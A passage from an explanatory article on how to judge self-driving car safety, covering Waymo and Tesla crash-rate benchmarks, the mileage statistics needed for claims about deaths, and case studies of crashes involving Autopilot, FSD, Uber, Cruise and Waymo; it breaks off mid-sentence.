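A stricter comparison would use a sober, attentive driver instead of the average one. Waymo uses a model of such a driver when it tests collision avoidance, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for these drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of the miles and cause half of the injury crashes. Everyone else would then cause injury crashes at 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%, of the average rate. That would lower the June benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.1, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 68% below it. To match Waymo, attentive drivers would have to crash about 82% less often than the average driver.

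The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A careful driver deciding whether a robotaxi would be safer than driving needs a stricter benchmark, and the published figures overstate the benefit for that person by an unknown amount. Deaths are still too rare in Waymo's data for a separate comparison with either benchmark.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

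Tesla makes a similar-sounding claim for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. In November 2025 the company said that cars using it travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The claim that the system is around seven times safer comes from these figures. The comparison is weaker than Waymo's, mainly because it measures a person and a computer driving together.

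Crashes that the owner prevents aren't counted, as with the safety drivers in Tesla's Bay Area taxis. Owners also decide when to switch the system on, so its record excludes difficult miles if they turn it off in a chaotic car park or a snowstorm. A low crash rate may be good evidence that attentive owners can use the system safely, but it doesn't show how often the software would crash without supervision.

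Road mix can create a large apparent gain even when the system adds nothing. Suppose all cars, assisted or not, have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads. Average drivers cover 30% of their miles on highways, and owners use the assistance system for trips that are 80% highway:

average drivers: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 crashes per million miles

assisted cars: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.80 crashes per million miles

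The assisted cars look almost twice as safe, although they are no safer on either kind of road. Waymo avoids this problem by removing freeways from the human data and weighting the data by location. A national average makes neither adjustment, even though Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and San Francisco differ by more than a factor of three.

Crash definitions matter just as much. Tesla's cars report their own collisions electronically, and the company counts one as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar single-use restraint. Figures for other drivers come from police records, which capture a different set of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that 78% of self-driving car incidents did not meet the standard of a typical police report, so a mismatch in definitions can change a crash rate severalfold.

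Tesla's methods address some objections to its crash comparisons. It counts a crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. It reports non-highway driving separately and claims a smaller but still large advantage there. It also compares Teslas using the system with Teslas driven without it. This is fairer than a comparison with the average American car, because the cars are similar and Teslas go further between crashes than the average car even without the system. Tesla can also reasonably say that it sells supervised driving, so the combined crash rate of driver and system is the one its customers experience.

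None of these answers accounts for drivers choosing when to use the system or correcting it. To estimate how much of the sevenfold difference remains after accounting for both, outside researchers would need crash reports and mileage by place, road type and mode of operation. They also lack adequate data for Tesla's driverless taxis, since Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

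## Working out how many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo's injury rate comes from about 180 crashes, enough for a fairly precise comparison with human drivers. Deaths are much rarer. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. This rate, the latest official one for a full year, is about one death for every 91 million miles.

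A thousand flawless ten-mile rides cover only 10,000 miles. Over that distance, even a car a thousand times as deadly as the average human-driven one would have roughly a 90% chance of killing no one.

### The rule of three

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of any number of deaths, *k*, when the expected number is *m*:

chance of *k* deaths = *e*⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

The expected number is the death rate multiplied by the miles driven. For no deaths at all, the formula shrinks to *e*⁻ᵐ.

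Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate, *r*, could still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which such a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the one at which the chance is exactly 5%:

*e*⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05

*r* × *n* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. After 30 million miles without a death, the bound is one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but those miles alone aren't enough evidence to establish that. To bring the bound down to the human rate, a fleet has to drive about 272 million miles without a death.

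### The RAND mileages

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, gives the best-known figures. They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to work out how far a fleet would have to drive to support each of three claims.

| Claim about the fleet | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
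| Its rate is no higher than the human one, and it has had no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three. For the second, a fleet as deadly as human drivers needs about 96 deaths before the estimate is precise enough, and 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row comes from a formula in which *A* is the improvement over human drivers and *H* is the human rate:

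miles = (1 − *A*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (*A*² × *H*)

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring a fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test. Without the 0.842, the distance drops to 5 billion miles, but the safer fleet would fail half the time, which could delay a useful technology. Small improvements are the hardest to prove because the formula divides by *A* squared. A fleet 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

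People who quote the 11 billion as the distance needed to prove self-driving cars safe leave out the 20%. A much safer fleet needs far less. Kalra and Paddock's formula is unsuitable for such a fleet, since it relies on an approximation that works only with about 30 deaths or more, but the Poisson distribution gives the answer directly. These are the distances at which the upper bound falls to the 2025 human rate:

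| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would average 1.3 deaths in 572 million miles, with an 87% chance of two or fewer, so about 570 million miles would usually be enough to show that it was safer.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, a larger fleet than any in 2016. Such a fleet would have taken 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million in 16 months and 11 billion in about 55 years. The study's main conclusion, that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them, has still held up, as Waymo has collected most of its miles by carrying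 the public. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives.

The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021, when 217 million miles without a death would have been enough to match it. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though the rate tends to be lower in first quarters than in the rest of the year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026, but the council produces its own series of estimates, so this figure shouldn't be compared with NHTSA's to judge a trend.

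### Three expected deaths for Waymo

At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would only just have come down to the human average.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, had three confirmed crashes through June. If none was fatal, that would be mildly encouraging, but if all three were, Waymo's death rate would be no better than the national average. The published figures therefore can't show whether its cars have a lower death rate.

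The national average is a poor benchmark for this fleet. It includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, and Kalra and Paddock chose it because they were studying cars that could drive anywhere. They noted that other kinds of automation need other benchmarks. State rates don't solve the problem. Arizona had 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, California 1.11, Texas 1.21 and Georgia 1.02. Weighting these by where Waymo drove raises the number of deaths expected from human drivers from 3.0 to 3.4. But Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, even though Arizona's death rate is higher than California's. Slow city traffic makes a given crash less deadly, but cities also have more pedestrians and junctions. If the right rate for Waymo's streets were half the national one, the expected number would be only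 1.5, and Waymo would need about 545 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers.

The mismatch between crashes and crashed vehicles also affects comparisons of death rates. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so a robotaxi company that counts every fatal crash its cars are in will usually look somewhat worse than it should against that rate.

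A car can be in a fatal crash without causing it. A robotaxi waiting at a red light, for example, may be the third car in a collision that a speeding driver started. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, but they illustrate why even an excellent driver would be involved in some fatal crashes. An analyst can count every fatal crash a driver is involved in or only those the driver caused, as long as the same rule applies to people and machines.

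### What Tesla's clean record is worth

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", as reported by Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. On a generous reading, the phrase means that no crash set off an airbag in any vehicle. Waymo's human benchmark for such crashes, across all its cities, is 1.61 per million miles:

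expected crashes = 0.38 × 1.61 ≈ 0.61

chance of none = *e*⁻⁰·⁶¹ ≈ 54%

Average human drivers would have had about an even chance of the same clean record. By the rule of three, Tesla's true rate could have been as high as 7.9 per million miles, five times the benchmark. The expected number of deaths was about 0.004.

The mileage then grew quickly. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes Tesla's safety report on its driverless fleet. The cars drove 3.1 million miles (about 5 million kilometres) between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla also estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over that distance.

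| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Tesla's count | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an injury | 9.1 | 0 | 1 in 9,000 |
| With an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 1 in 60 |
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

If Tesla's benchmark is right, the airbag result now puts the upper bound on Tesla's airbag rate about a quarter below the human rate. The result can't show whether Tesla is as safe as Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's airbag rate would have had a 41% chance of a clean record over the same distance, and a somewhat worse fleet could have had one too. It is also almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have averaged only about 0.03 deaths over that distance.

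Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded case, another vehicle hit an SUV and threw it into a robotaxi that had stopped at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo counts injuries regardless of who hit whom, and at its rate a fleet would have about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have 9.1 over that distance, and if that figure includes every injury crash, the comparison favors Tesla. Adding the excluded case would still leave Tesla well ahead, since human drivers would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of having one injury crash or none. To Tesla's credit, its figures include crashes that happened while a remote operator was helping or had taken control.

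Some coverage claimed more than Tesla did. The headline *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) translates as "5 million km without a single accident, 7 times safer than a human". But Webtekno, a Turkish technology site, describes 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed of about one mile an hour.

Webtekno also looked at eight crash reports for the Cybercab. Four were for crashes in driverless service, all at about 5 miles an hour or less. In one, the car drove into a hole in a car park, and in another it lightly touched another vehicle. The other four, including both crashes with reported injuries, came from high-speed tests of driver assistance with a test driver at the wheel. In one of these tests, in Philadelphia in September, a Cybercab hit another vehicle on a motorway at about 53 miles an hour.

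The test crashes don't belong in the driverless record, because a person was supervising. The driverless record is also a poor guide to safety on motorways, because the robotaxi service avoids them. A car at 50 miles an hour has a hundred times the kinetic energy it has at 5, so a mistake that dents a bumper in a car park could kill someone on a motorway.

Other conditions are just as thinly covered. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that 862,000 of the miles were at night but only 113,000 were in rain. For the rain miles alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the airbag-crash rate of about 16 times Waymo's average human benchmark. The service still closed at 10 p.m. in early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), so it missed the riskier late-night hours. Austin later extended its hours to midnight.

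The live counter on Tesla's site showed about 3.64 million miles on 25 October, roughly half a million more than a week earlier. At that pace Tesla would need about ten years to reach 272 million miles, though its fleet is still growing.

### When the software changes

The calculations so far treat a fleet as one driver whose ability stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Teslarati reported that early versions of Tesla's v15, which has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, were already running on the robotaxi fleet in September with about 40% of the planned improvements. Some of the 3.1 million miles were therefore driven on older software.

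Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software versions. It argues that most of the miles are recent, that splitting the data would make each result less certain, and that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's average effect so far, but less useful for judging a recent update. If Waymo restarted the count every three months, it would cover about 51 million miles each time. Human drivers would average 0.56 deaths over that distance and have a 57% chance of none, so no version would last long enough to test its death rate.

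Updates also make the Poisson distribution's assumption that crashes are independent less likely to hold. A faulty update can reach thousands of cars in a short time, and several may then fail in the same way, whereas one person's bad driving doesn't lead other drivers to make the same mistake.

Discarding all the old miles would be too harsh, though, because most updates leave much of the system unchanged and companies test them before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system safety mailing list, describes a more realistic approach. Its author and several colleagues revisited the RAND problem and asked how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Engineers start with some confidence because nobody would build such a car without many precautions.

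Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Suppose a car is either good, with a tenth of the human death rate, or bad, with three times the human rate. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that it is good after a stretch without deaths:

| Confidence before driving | After 10 million miles | After 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 73% |
| 50% | 58% | 96% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.5% |

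Ten million safe miles barely change anyone's opinion, and a sceptic and an optimist still disagree after a hundred million. Confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it, and strong claims remain hard to prove. A software update moves the fleet part of the way back towards the first column, by an amount that depends on the size of the change and the quality of the tests. Moving to new conditions, such as freeways or snow, has a similar effect even if the software stays the same.

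### Using less serious crashes instead

Deaths are too rare to measure directly, so researchers count more frequent events, called surrogates. Kusano and colleagues, with 56.7 million miles of driving, chose injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries partly because there were enough miles to test them statistically. A surrogate also has to be serious enough to be related to deaths. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, so counting these collisions would be a poor guide to deaths.

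A surrogate works only if its ratio to the event it stands in for stays the same. For human drivers, the ratio seems fairly steady. Waymo's benchmarks imply 17 to 20 injury crashes for each serious-injury crash in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, but 29 in Atlanta. Waymo's own cars had about 182 injury crashes and 3 serious-injury crashes, a ratio of roughly 60. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, even with only three serious-injury crashes. Waymo's injury crashes seem to be milder than those of human drivers.

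The ratio therefore differs between injuries and serious injuries, and it could differ again for deaths, so any prediction is imprecise. The three deaths expected at the national rate would become about 0.5 if deaths fell by 82%, as Waymo's injury crashes did, or about 0.16 if they fell by 95%, as its serious-injury crashes did.

There are reasons to expect deaths to fall at least as much as injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%, and software has none of these problems. Waymo also says its cars keep to the speed limit and its passengers must wear seat belts.

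On the other hand, a machine may have deadly failures that people don't. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes, 3 of them fatal, while a robotaxi fleet has 200, 6 of them fatal because it sometimes fails to see a person lying in the road. The fleet's injury crash rate is 80% lower, but its fatal crash rate is twice as high. Waymo guards against a milder form of this error by including deaths in its serious-injury category, so a system that killed people instead of injuring them wouldn't look safe. Waymo has had only three crashes in that category, so the danger to look for is a kind of failure too rare to have happened yet.

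## Sorting fatal and serious crashes by who was driving

People still die in crashes attributed to self-driving cars, and those crashes involve three kinds of driving. Most of the deaths happened in cars with driver assistance, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. One well-known death involved a test car with a paid safety driver at the wheel. Only a few deaths have involved driverless cars.

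Tesla has cars in all three groups, so you can't tell from the maker's name who was driving in a crash. Owners supervise Full Self-Driving (FSD), safety drivers sit in Tesla's Bay Area taxis, and its taxis in Texas and Florida run without a driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about the driverless taxis and lists four reports and no crashes. The agency's larger investigations of FSD cover cars that people are supposed to supervise.

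Within each group, a driving system can be involved in a crash without causing it. It is involved if it was on at the time, even if another vehicle hit its car. It is a cause if a competent driver in its place would have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Legal fault is a separate judgement, and police or a jury may divide it among several people and companies.

On 22 October 2026 a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a freeway in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police that FSD was on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). Dashcam video showed the man stepping into the path of the car, which was travelling at about 70 miles an hour, before it braked and swerved. If the driver is right, FSD was involved, but an alert human might have hit the man too. It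 is unclear from the published description of the video whether the software or the driver braked.

Four months earlier, a Tesla in driver-assistance mode had crashed at high speed through the brick wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, according to NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man*. An attentive driver would rarely hit a house, but investigators would need the car's data logs to tell whether the software failed or the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

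### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Investigators' category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
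| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta, an early version of FSD, was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

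Of the 29 fatal crashes, investigators excluded 15 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. The main concern was the 13 fatal frontal crashes, which killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before impact. In one fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a turning lorry that an attentive driver could have seen in time.

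NHTSA mainly criticised Autopilot for letting drivers stop paying attention. Drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. Autopilot also resisted small steering corrections and turned off automatic steering if the driver persisted, while rival systems let the driver correct the car and then resumed steering. Some Tesla drivers turned off automatic steering without realising it, leaving only the cruise control on. NHTSA studied 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

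Tesla recalled the system in December 2023, and NHTSA closed the investigation but opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's counts don't give a crash rate, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record, and a damaged antenna can stop a car from sending any report.

Unofficial totals are higher but less certain. The *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*, filed with the Oregon legislature as public testimony, counts 65 reported deaths by October 2025. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three further fatal American crashes in which one of the systems was reported as on. The federal records were redacted, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the systems caused the crashes or were only in use at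 the time.

A jury divided the blame in one case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

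Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury rejected the idea that a careless driver leaves the maker with no responsibility, but its verdict doesn't establish how often Autopilot causes crashes.

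### Full Self-Driving in glare and at red lights

FSD includes software that is supposed to detect when the car's cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this warning system in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for review.

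In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either failed to recognise glare, airborne dust or similar conditions, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on a better warning system the day after it reported the fatal crash, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

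The agency sent Tesla 24 further requests in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 August. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), one was for records related to an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Investigators think the document may show what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras after removing radar from its cars. They also asked about a 2024 change that turned a red visibility alert yellow and removed its sound.

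A second investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other drivers reported that FSD moved into an oncoming lane with little warning.

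By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for its view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. In many Autopilot crashes, the driver had time to intervene but wasn't watching. However, if a car that has stopped correctly at a red light suddenly pulls out, even an attentive driver may not have time. Neither FSD investigation is publicly known to have led to a recall by late November 2026.

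A crash in China shows how little time a driver can have even after a warning. On 29 March 2025, three university students died in a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway in Anhui province. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car was in assisted driving at 116 km/h (72 mph) as it approached a lane closed for roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. Two to four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph). Stopping from the original speed takes roughly four seconds of hard braking, so even an instant reaction would probably only have reduced the force of the impact.

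### Why people supervise reliable systems badly

People are poor at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second. Supervising a car on an empty motorway is much like this deliberately dull task.

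In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers had to fly a simulated aircraft and, at the same time, catch any engine fault that an automatic monitoring system missed. They caught about 82% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. They seem to have learned from the system's steady performance that they could look elsewhere.

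Watching the road doesn't always prevent a crash, either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object. They apparently expected the car to avoid it, and a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't detect that expectation.

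Better software can therefore leave the combined system no safer:

uncaught failures per mile = software failures per mile × share that the driver misses

Suppose a system fails once every 100 miles and the driver misses 1% of the failures, so one goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but the driver relaxes and misses 10%, that rate stays the same. If the driver falls asleep and misses them all, it rises to one every 1,000 miles. These figures are invented, and real drivers may not relax that much. Driver assistance could also prevent more crashes than inattention causes.

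Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* describes an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Owners had got around the cabin camera with a folded banknote or sunglasses. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, objected to an alert that tells drowsy drivers to stay attentive while using FSD, because it could encourage tired people to turn the system on.

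On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though nobody had independently confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If his account is accurate, the car missed cones, flares and emergency lights, and its attention checks failed to stop him from using FSD while he slept.

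### The test car in Tempe

The same problem affects safety drivers in test cars, even though they are paid to watch. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

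| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, no crossing predicted |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane |
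| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. Calculating a direction takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated her as standing still again. It also used the label to predict where an object would go, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

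When the software finally detected the danger, it waited a second before acting. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard, and they relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. They had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

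The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

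The software's errors therefore helped cause the crash, even though the NTSB listed the human operator's failure first. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's known weaknesses without making sure she was paying attention.

### The Cruise car that drove on

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

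The human driver caused the first collision, but Cruise's software caused the dragging. Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor crash, but the software did it without recognising that a person was under the car. A human driver who had just seen someone land in front of the bonnet would probably not have moved the car.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and regulators accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) cites the self-driving specialist Brad Templeton, who argues that Cruise's handling of the aftermath contributed more to its shutdown than the first collision did.

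### Deaths involving Waymo cars

Three people are publicly known to have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. All three of the Waymos were empty.

| Death | What started the crash | What the Waymo was doing |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, January 2025, a person in another car | A speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a red light | Waiting at the light |
| Tempe, September 2025, a motorcyclist | The motorcycle hit the Waymo from behind | Slowing to turn right |
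| Dallas, August 2026, a pedestrian | An SUV hit the man from behind | Slowing because he had entered the road |

In Tempe, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing driver ran over him and fled. This account comes from Waymo's filing to NHTSA. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713* reproduces the filing and notes that a company's report doesn't establish who was responsible. Boing Boing (2025) adds that police were looking for that driver.

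The Dallas crash began much as Cruise's did, with another vehicle throwing a pedestrian towards a robotaxi. Waymo said its car was travelling at about 24 miles an hour when it detected the man 150 feet ahead, on the far side of the road. The car had slowed to about 5 miles an hour by the time the SUV threw him about 30 feet into the car's left side, and it then stopped and stayed where it was. Alvarez reports that police said nobody was at fault.

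Several recent serious crashes also began with another driver. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). On 16 November three people went to hospital after a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix, according to Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026). Both Waymos were stopped at a junction when an oncoming car hit one and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries, reportedly the driver of the oncoming car.

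Waymo's cars cause some crashes. Boing Boing describes an investigation by the broadcaster Arizona's Family, which collected 71 police reports on crashes involving Waymos. Officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of them, or about nine. The reporters also found at least one case in which a Waymo appeared to make other vehicles crash without being hit itself. A count of Waymo's own collisions would miss that crash.

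Passengers can also get hurt without a collision. In November 2025 a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car. Waymo said he had opened the door while the car was going 35 miles an hour and tried to leave before it stopped, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. An officer overheard the teenager saying that the car had told him to get out. Staying in place, which would have spared the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, kept the wheel on the teenager's foot.

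### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Unlike in the three deaths, the Waymo itself hit a pedestrian, and no other vehicle pushed either of them.

Federal accounts differ on where the child came from. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car, reports that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between that car and the SUV stopped in front of it. The Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction to the queue at 17 miles an hour. The limit there was 25, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended about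 40 feet earlier.

Waymo said its car braked to below 6 miles an hour before impact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If so, the difference matters a great deal, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed:

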